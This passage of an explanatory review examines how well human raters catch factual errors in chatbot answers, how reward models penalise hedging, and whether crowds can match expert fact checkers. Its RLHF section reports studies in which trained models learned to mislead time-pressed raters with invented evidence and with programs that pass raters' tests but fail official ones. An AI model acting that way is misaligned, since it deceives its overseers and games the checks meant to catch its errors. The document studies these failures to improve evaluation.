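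The results probably differ from those of the medical study partly because these raters judged a single claim against a single document, while the medical raters had to notice an error in a long, mostly correct answer without being told where to look. Mistakes in either direction matter when the labels are used to test models. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous items, one specialised fact-checking model fell from second place to fifth among nine.

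### Oversight and real disagreement

If one rater flags a claim and another passes it, the second may have missed an error or may disagree that there is one. Pointing out the suspected error and asking the second rater again can show which.

One of the medical answers named both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The medical expert who adjudicated it saw nothing wrong at first. After reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically doesn't cause greasy stools, the expert admitted the oversight and explained that the body absorbs fat further up the gut.

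Another answer said Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A first-pass rater objected. The fact checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of those effects and called the claim a fabrication. The medical expert read the same objection and still considered the claim correct, since some patients do have this complication. The two adjudicators relied on different evidence, so more careful reading would not have resolved their disagreement.

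Adjudicators who reach the same verdict can still disagree about what is wrong. The fact checker and the medical expert both found a major error in an answer that said people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the standard calorie intake. The fact checker objected to that figure, citing a children's hospital that recommends teenagers with the condition get 30% to 50% more calories than other teenagers need. The medical expert thought the figure was about right for many children and flagged the section for other reasons.

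Adjudicators of the same kind also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 92, but their alpha was only 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error. That estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27). The fact checkers provide clearer evidence of disagreement, since pairs of them gave opposite verdicts on a third of 203 sections. Some of this may be due to fatigue or a wrong click, and Cecil and Freedman say that their data cannot separate such slips from differences of opinion. Adjudication added errors to their list, but its verdicts are still open to dispute.

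*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer view of raters' reasons because the raters wrote them down. Specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from chatbot answers about politics and current events. They were told to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to call doubtful claims true. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.39. Specialists on the same project agreed far more on whether an answer was politically neutral (alpha 0.72), although neutrality sounds like the more subjective question.

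Most of the disagreement about facts was over how strictly to judge a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists could find the same government statements and still disagree on whether they add up to "most states".

Strictness did not explain all the disagreements between the specialists and an automatic judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Senior fact checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had called true and the judge had called false. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one answer said that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A specialist could have missed the error or decided that the claim was close enough to the truth. Wilde and colleagues do not say how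 many of the 60% were plain errors. They also built the judge, so they were not neutral reviewers of its work.

Other researchers give doubtful cases their own label. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 11 people, most of them specialists in detecting unsupported statements, to check 660 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The checkers labelled a statement "unwanted" if it was clearly unsupported and unwelcome, "benign" if the source did not support it but a reader would accept it as true or sensible, and "questionable" if different people would classify it differently.

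When the raters worked alone, their agreement (alpha) was sometimes as low as 0. It rose sharply after they discussed their disagreements, even though they were encouraged to hold their ground if they were confident. The discussion may have pressured them somewhat to conform, but Bao and colleagues concluded that even experienced professionals overlook errors. The remaining disagreement was mostly about borderline summaries. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either clean or clearly faulty, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category.

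Counting grey areas as errors can raise a model's apparent error rate considerably. GPT-4o had an unwanted statement in 39% of its summaries, but the rate rose to 52% when questionable cases were included and to 66% when benign ones were added as well. Bao and colleagues chose summaries that divided automatic detectors, so none of these figures is GPT-4o's usual error rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a later method, FaithJudge, in which an automatic judge reads human-annotated answers based on the same source before it rules on a new one. The judge could learn the annotators' oversights along with their standards.

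Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous items by cause. Incomplete or indirect information in the document accounted for 38%, vague wording for 30%, and dependence on outside knowledge for 20%. For example, one article used both "Red Devils" and "United" for the same football club. A rater who did not know Manchester United's nickname could reasonably mark a claim as unsupported when a fan would accept it.

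To reduce oversights, a developer can give raters more time or a list of suspected errors. Neither will clarify what counts as "most states", which calls for a more precise rule or a label for recording doubt.

### What published studies report

Readers of a study based on human ratings often cannot tell how far the raters agreed. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts written by models. Only 46% gave a figure for agreement. Some papers had only one rater, but even among those with more than one, the share was just 51%. About 30% explained how they had resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

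Reporting seems to have improved. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites an earlier review in which only 18% of 135 papers reported agreement between raters, though the two reviews covered different kinds of papers. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. They also found that reporting improved over time, but papers still often left out agreement figures and adjudication, especially when the ratings were used to evaluate a model.

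Mei and colleagues warn that a single agreement figure can mix differences of opinion with the effects of unclear instructions. Their reviewers agreed on 81% of yes/no questions about the papers, with a kappa of 0.51. The medical raters had higher raw agreement, at 85%, but far lower agreement after correcting for chance. The percentages alone would make the medical ratings look more reliable. Cecil and Freedman published the number of pairs who both flagged an item, both passed it or disagreed, so readers can calculate the corrected agreement.

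## Why do confident answers pass inspection, and what do models learn from that?

A typical rater of the medical answers missed about four in five errors. Raters miss more errors in answers that sound confident. If the oversights were random, raters would still favour accurate answers on average, and a developer could make up for the oversights by collecting more judgements. But more judgements don't remove a bias that most raters share, so a model trained on them can win approval by sounding confident.

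### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave two groups of crowd workers the same answers. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked any of ten kinds of error they found, including false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by people or by models now long out of date, such as Falcon 40B and Command 52B.

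The researchers used both sets of judgements to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors far less. Some people giving overall scores may have noticed the false statements and not minded, while others may have missed them. Either way, training on such scores would tend to favour a plausible guess over an admission that the model can't answer.

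For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to some of the prompts, telling the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
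|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, found at most 15 faulty ones in any style, and knew what they were testing. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

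Crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, few probably did much searching. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

Raters' general impressions of an answer also affected their judgments of its accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. Similarly, raters may report fewer errors in a fluent, confident answer because it makes a good impression.

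Another group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores, but good answers are usually persuasive, so the correlation doesn't show how much tone alone raised the scores. The hidden instructions are a better test of tone's effect. Authoritative answers scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. That could mean raters dislike doubt, but the models also refused 24% of the requests when told to be cautious, and raters dislike refusals.

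### What readers can tell from an explanation

A confident tone can do harm because models also sound confident when they are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell when a model is right. The researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Stronger models have since replaced all three. For the trivia, the researchers told participants not to look up the answers.

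The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

One measure, called the AUC, was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' calculations therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it didn't reach the readers.

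Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The size of that gap partly reflects how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

New participants then saw explanations that varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They adjusted their confidence to match these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations (typically about 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. A detailed justification may therefore make a rater more certain without helping them judge whether the answer is true.

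When the researchers kept only the responses in which the opening phrase matched the model's own confidence, readers' estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy. They made this selection after collecting the responses, so nobody used a system that always phrased its answers this way. Still, the result suggests that readers can use honest expressions of doubt.

Models' ordinary wording is a poor guide to their confidence. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and report its uncertainty. They adjusted the reported uncertainty to fit the model's actual accuracy. A version of GPT-4o trained on human ratings then scored how assertive each explanation sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, where 0 means no relationship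 and 1 a perfect one.

The correlation fell to about 0.05 in a smaller sample, for which 467 Americans also rated how assertive the explanations sounded. This figure is less informative because Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. That would have weakened the link between certainty and wording even if GPT-4's original explanations had matched its confidence perfectly.

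A plainly worded answer can seem as certain as an emphatic one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of a chatbot's answer. Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it opened with a plain one such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

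Misplaced confidence also had a lasting effect. In a separate game, Zhou and colleagues gave players feedback after each of 50 questions. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but emphatic, and every later answer used emphasis and doubt correctly. That group made the right decision on 86% of the later questions, compared with 98% for players who had instead seen five correct answers expressed with doubt.

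### From raters' choices to reward models

Zhou and colleagues examined whether raters reward emphatic language, which could explain why models sound confident. They found no such preference in four datasets of comparisons used to train a public reward model. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, while hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%, respectively. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

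These differences are small, and some may not be due to tone. A model probably hedges more on harder questions, so the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. But the reward model trained on this data penalized hedging heavily. Zhou and colleagues used it to score openings like those in the capital-cities experiment. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

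The plain opening scored 5.89 points higher than the hedged one. Under the formula that converts score differences into predicted choices, a rater would have a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain opening. The raters' actual preference was far weaker. However, reward models don't usually score openings without an answer, so the penalty for hedging might be smaller in complete answers.

The language models showed a similar change. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases. Since raters didn't prefer emphasis, the change probably came from the penalty on hedging.

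Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested complete answers. They used the same public reward model and four newer ones, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. They argue that a sound reward model should score answers in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

With this ordering, a hedge lowers the reward when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. A language model would gain from hedging only when an answer was likely enough to be wrong. If a reward model scores hedged answers lower in both cases, the language model never gains from hedging, however likely the answer is to be wrong.

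Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers from four sets of test questions, including school maths and general knowledge. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the rate at which the models scored it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training with such a reward model can therefore favour a false answer over a true one because the false one sounds surer.

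The repair they propose changes the reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. For every answer, the reward model computes a long list of numbers, h, just before it produces a score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct answers, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which hedging shifts the numbers. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

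h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1, all of it is removed, and the reward model calculates its score from the rest.

This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but they scored hedged answers higher where that ranking had been wrong.

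The same method worked less consistently when the confidence was an explicit label. Fein and colleagues adapted a test by Leng and colleagues (2025), attaching "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measuring how well the label each reward model preferred correlated with whether its answer was right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model at α = 1, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preference for certain labels evidently contained some useful information, which the repair removed. Fein and colleagues did not test whether training a language model with the repaired rewards made it better calibrated.

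### Biases that raters share and biases that reward models add

To fix these problems, a developer needs to know whether they come from the raters or the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the two by testing people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers in each pair to differ mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair, and four reward models based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 scored the same pairs.

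Reward models and people made similar choices about lists. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and differed from the majority of human judges in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed from the majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, a slight dislike, compared with +0.36 for the reward models' choices.

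A likely reason is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The preference is slight, and raters may have chosen those answers for other reasons, such as better content. But a reward model that learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality would predict the raters' choices a little better than one that ignored it. The strong penalty on hedging that Zhou and colleagues found may have the same origin, although hedging was not among the five features.

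Vagueness matters most for factual accuracy. A rater can check a specific claim about how exercise affects diabetes, but "exercise supports health" is hard to fault because it says so little. If the reward model gives higher scores to vague answers, a language model can reduce its visible errors by making fewer claims that anyone could prove wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took answers that had lost a comparison, added one of the five features and still labeled them as the losing answers. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the reward models had favored no more than people did. Such training can remove a preference that the reward model added to people's own. But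 if people themselves overlook errors in confident answers, a reward model that matches their judgments perfectly will still reward those answers.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces more misleading answers, which biased scores don't prove. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had written them.

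One task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students hired through Upwork, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The reference labels came from people who had read the passages without a time limit.

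The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote the programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. For both tasks, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The researchers did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

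| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved 24.1 percentage points more of the wrong reading answers with the first reward model, and 18.3 points more of the faulty programs. Their overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models had barely improved at either task. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

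Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

After RLHF, the wrong answers were harder to catch. The reading-comprehension model had sometimes started an answer by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One rater accepted a false answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

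After RLHF, programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the rater's first test.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

At a normal reading speed, a rater can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Raters therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and they were wrong about 40% of the time even before RLHF. The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't by itself explain the rise in errors. But a rater with more time could expose invented evidence by checking the passage, and Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits. Their results apply best to hurried rating, such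 as the claim-by-claim checks of biographies.

The programming reward also makes the result less surprising. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing simple tests because their raters usually wrote two or three such tests per program, and this reward predicted the raters' verdicts almost as well as another rater's verdict did. But a model trained to pass simple tests is likely to fool people who check programs with simple tests. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward misses the same errors as the raters, although no human judgements went into that reward directly.

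The reading experiment has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage. Both scored only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The language model was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage during training. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 89% lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had to guess an answer and then argue for it.

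Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They report that accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When the new model was given the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage seems to account for most of the improvement.

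*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues defending their design. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long sources. The second point is partly reasonable, since raters often judge facts without looking them up. But the raters in their study had the passage, and the original paper doesn't mention that the reward models lacked it. It presents the set-up as standard practice, in contrast to studies that deliberately build in a flaw. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a reward can't detect the truth than of what RLHF usually does.

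The programming result is less affected. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Still, the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Their corrected model was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and nobody judged whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch. To settle the question for the reading task, someone would have to show raters the corrected model's wrong answers from before and after RLHF, and ideally give them more than three minutes to check.

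## Can many non-experts together match a specialist?

A developer who can't rely on one rater can ask several and use the majority answer. Non-experts are easier to find than specialists and usually cheaper. If they make different mistakes, a small group of them can be far more accurate than any one member.

### How much a vote should help

Suppose five raters judge whether a claim is true. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one rater is wrong tells us nothing about the others. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

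P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five raters are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four. If p = 0.75, the terms are 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237, and the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such raters, it would be right 95% of the time.

By the same formula, a majority vote does worse than a single rater when p is below one half. The first-pass medical raters each caught about 21% of the errors, so a majority of five would catch only about 7% if their mistakes were independent. Flagging a section whenever at least one of the five raters objects would catch 69%, but it would also include every rater's false alarms.

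In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how much majority voting improved raters' accuracy. They recruited 475 people through Prolific, screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The participants researched 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 80.6%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, the gain would have been more than 14 points. Some sentences had fewer than five ratings, but that can't explain the shortfall, because even three independent raters would have reached 84.4%.

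This is probably because the raters often made the same mistakes. Some claims mislead most people. For example, if the top search result for the weekly asylum payment predates the last increase, most raters will find the old figure of £8.86 and accept it. Raters may also share biases. La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, found that crowd workers generally overestimate how truthful statements are.

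Either problem could produce a shortfall about as large as the one Jain and colleagues found. The first three crowds in this table are invented, and each has an average accuracy of 75%.

| Crowd | One rater | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five raters, each right about 75% of claims of every kind | 75% | 89.6% |
| Five raters, each right about 87.5% of ordinary claims and 25% of misleading ones, which make up a fifth of the total | 75% | 80.8% |
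| Five raters who each accept 90% of true claims but catch only 40% of false ones, which make up 30% of the total | 75% | 78.9% |
| DeepMind's raters, 5.5 per sentence on average | 75.1% | 80.6% |

Hiring more people would not help the second crowd. A very large one would be right about nearly all the ordinary claims and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy would settle at 80%.

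Practice may help more than extra votes. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individuals working without help averaged 82.7%, more than the majority vote had achieved the first time. The sentences were the same, though, so some raters may have remembered them.

### Giving better raters more weight

A simple vote counts careful and careless raters equally. A developer can instead hide test questions with known answers among the other items, then drop the raters who do badly or give their votes less weight. Twenty questions are enough to identify someone who is clicking at random, but they give only a rough measure of accuracy. A rater who is right 75% of the time will score below 65% or above 85% on about one such test in five. If the developer chooses clear-cut questions, a high score may reflect attention more than skill at judging difficult claims.

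Once the developer knows a rater's accuracy p, the best weight for that rater's vote is:

weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

This follows from Bayes' rule if the raters make independent mistakes, are equally accurate on true and false claims, and start with no reason to favour either verdict. Each vote then multiplies the odds of its verdict by p ÷ (1 − p), and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

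Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy calls a claim false and two raters with 60% accuracy call it true. The first vote has a weight of log 9 = 2.20, and the other two have log 1.5 = 0.405 each, or 0.81 together, so the single rater wins. The odds that the claim is false are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or 80%. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy to outvote the one with 90%. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their verdict is usually right.

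Often the developer has no known answers to test raters with. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure that estimates the raters' reliability and the correct verdicts together, using only the ratings. For true and false claims, it works like this:

1. Give each claim a provisional probability of being false, equal to the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct. Use them to estimate what share of all claims are false, how often each rater flags false claims, and how often each rater flags true ones.
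3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each claim is false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Take the third crowd in the table. With enough ratings, the procedure should discover that 30% of the claims are false and that each rater flags 40% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Now suppose two of the five raters flag a claim. Step 3 compares two possibilities:

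If the claim is false: 0.3 × 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.0104

If the claim is true: 0.7 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.0051

The probability that the claim is false is 0.0104 ÷ (0.0104 + 0.0051) = 67%, although a majority vote would have accepted it. These raters overlook most false claims, so three acceptances are weaker evidence than two objections. Accounting for this would raise the crowd's accuracy from 78.9% to 84.2%.

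So the procedure can correct a habit that all the raters share, as long as they overlook different claims. When they all make an error about the same claim, nothing in their ratings reveals it, so the procedure can't correct it. If one rater does object, the procedure treats the objection as a probable mistake and may lower that rater's weight on other claims too. The freelancers who read the summary of the valentine story all missed the same error, so no weighting of their verdicts could have revealed it.

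Hidden test questions are similarly limited because they reveal mistakes only where the developer knows the answer. If the developer believes the same falsehood as most raters, the test will penalize the few who know better.

### Can crowds judge the news?

Two studies from 2021 compared crowds with professional fact checkers and came to different conclusions. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from a collection supplied by Facebook, whose systems had favoured articles that looked misleading, had spread widely, or dealt with civic or health topics. Three freelance fact checkers researched every article. 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, taking about 36 seconds per article.

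Allen and colleagues averaged the accuracy ratings of crowds balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When the raters could see who had published each article, the average rating of an eight-person crowd correlated with the fact checkers' average rating at 0.58. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66. The fact checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, so the researchers concluded that a small crowd could match professionals.

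That comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it was. An average of three fact checkers' ratings contains less individual error than one fact checker's rating, so the crowd's ratings correlate more strongly with it. If the three used the scale in similar ways, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a typical fact checker among them. The 22 people therefore came close to a professional but probably didn't do better.

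The fact checkers also disagreed a good deal, with all three choosing the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles. For the articles they agreed on, a crowd of 26 had at least a 90% chance of rating a true article higher than one that wasn't true. For the others, the chance was between 74% and 78%.

Allen and colleagues also tried selecting better raters. People who knew more about politics, or who did better on a test of analytical thinking, agreed more with the fact checkers. A 26-person crowd made up only of such people was not significantly better than a mixed one, but selection made it possible to use about half as many raters.

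Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, set a harder test. They chose 135 popular articles and collected 12,883 ratings from ordinary Americans, about 95 per article, within 72 hours of publication. Professional fact checkers judged the same articles in the same period, and their most common verdict served as the reference label. The researchers described the results in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*:

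| Who judged | Agreement with the reference label |
|---|---|
| Crowds, simple vote | Below 63% |
| Crowds with high political knowledge, simple vote | 64% |
| One professional, compared with the other professionals | 72.8% |

Machine-learning methods for combining the ratings raised the best crowds to 68%, close to the benchmark of 69.4% for a single professional on the articles used for that test. One of those crowds had 25 ordinary members, and the other had 10 with high political knowledge. They came this close only with help from an algorithm that had learned from professional verdicts on other articles.

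Godel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different results. Their articles all came from low-quality sites known for publishing false stories, while Facebook's collection included mainstream news. In unpublished work, Godel's team had found that people judge mainstream news more accurately. Their articles were new, whereas many of Facebook's were months or years old and had better-established facts. And their raters received the full article instead of a headline and a few lines. The two teams also measured success differently, so nobody can say how much of the gap each reason explains.

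The less favourable study is probably the better guide for developers. A false claim in a chatbot's answer tends to sound as credible as the true ones around it, and questions about recent events may have no settled answer to look up. Raters also can't use a publisher's reputation as a clue, and in the study by Allen and colleagues, hiding the publisher made the crowd slightly worse.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

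A political majority in a crowd can outvote everyone else whatever the facts are. Allen and colleagues avoided this by balancing their crowds. Community Notes, on the social network X, deals with it by how it counts votes. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally displayed a note if a majority found it helpful, but in March 2022 it began requiring agreement across different points of view instead (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

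*Fact-check?* (2026) identifies the method as matrix factorization. In simplified form, it tries to predict every rating from five numbers:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on their politics. If people with one viewpoint like a note and people with the opposite viewpoint don't, the last term accounts for that pattern, and the approval adds little to the note's helpfulness score. A note gets a high helpfulness score only if raters like it more than their viewpoints would predict.

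Suppose 90 of 100 raters share one viewpoint and the other 10 hold the opposite one. All 90 like note A, but none of the 10 do. Note B is liked by 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Note A leads 90% to 80% if every rater counts equally, but note B leads 80% to 50% if the program gives the two viewpoints equal weight.

This reduces errors that come from taking sides. It doesn't help when people on both sides believe the same falsehood.

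The notes seem to be accurate, at least on one subject. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a random sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, of which 97% were accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. But a fact-checking system also needs to catch errors. Like the medical raters, the volunteers are usually right when they object, but they let most problems through.

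*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes, with more than 35 million ratings, from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed only 10% of the notes, and 30% of those later disappeared when further ratings changed their status. Many of the notes that X never displayed may have been unnecessary or wrong, so the 10% doesn't measure recall. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* looked at false claims that had attracted a lot of attention during two hurricanes in 2024 and found that 10% of them had a visible note.

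Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) suggest in *The Laziness of the Crowd* that some errors go uncorrected because they are hard to check. They asked 382 people to rate 2,250 posts about vaccines on how believable they were and how hard they would be to check. Volunteers had proposed a note for every post. The chance that a note was displayed was 9.3% for posts that seemed easiest to check, 5.0% for those that seemed hardest, and 4.6% for those that seemed both hard to check and believable.

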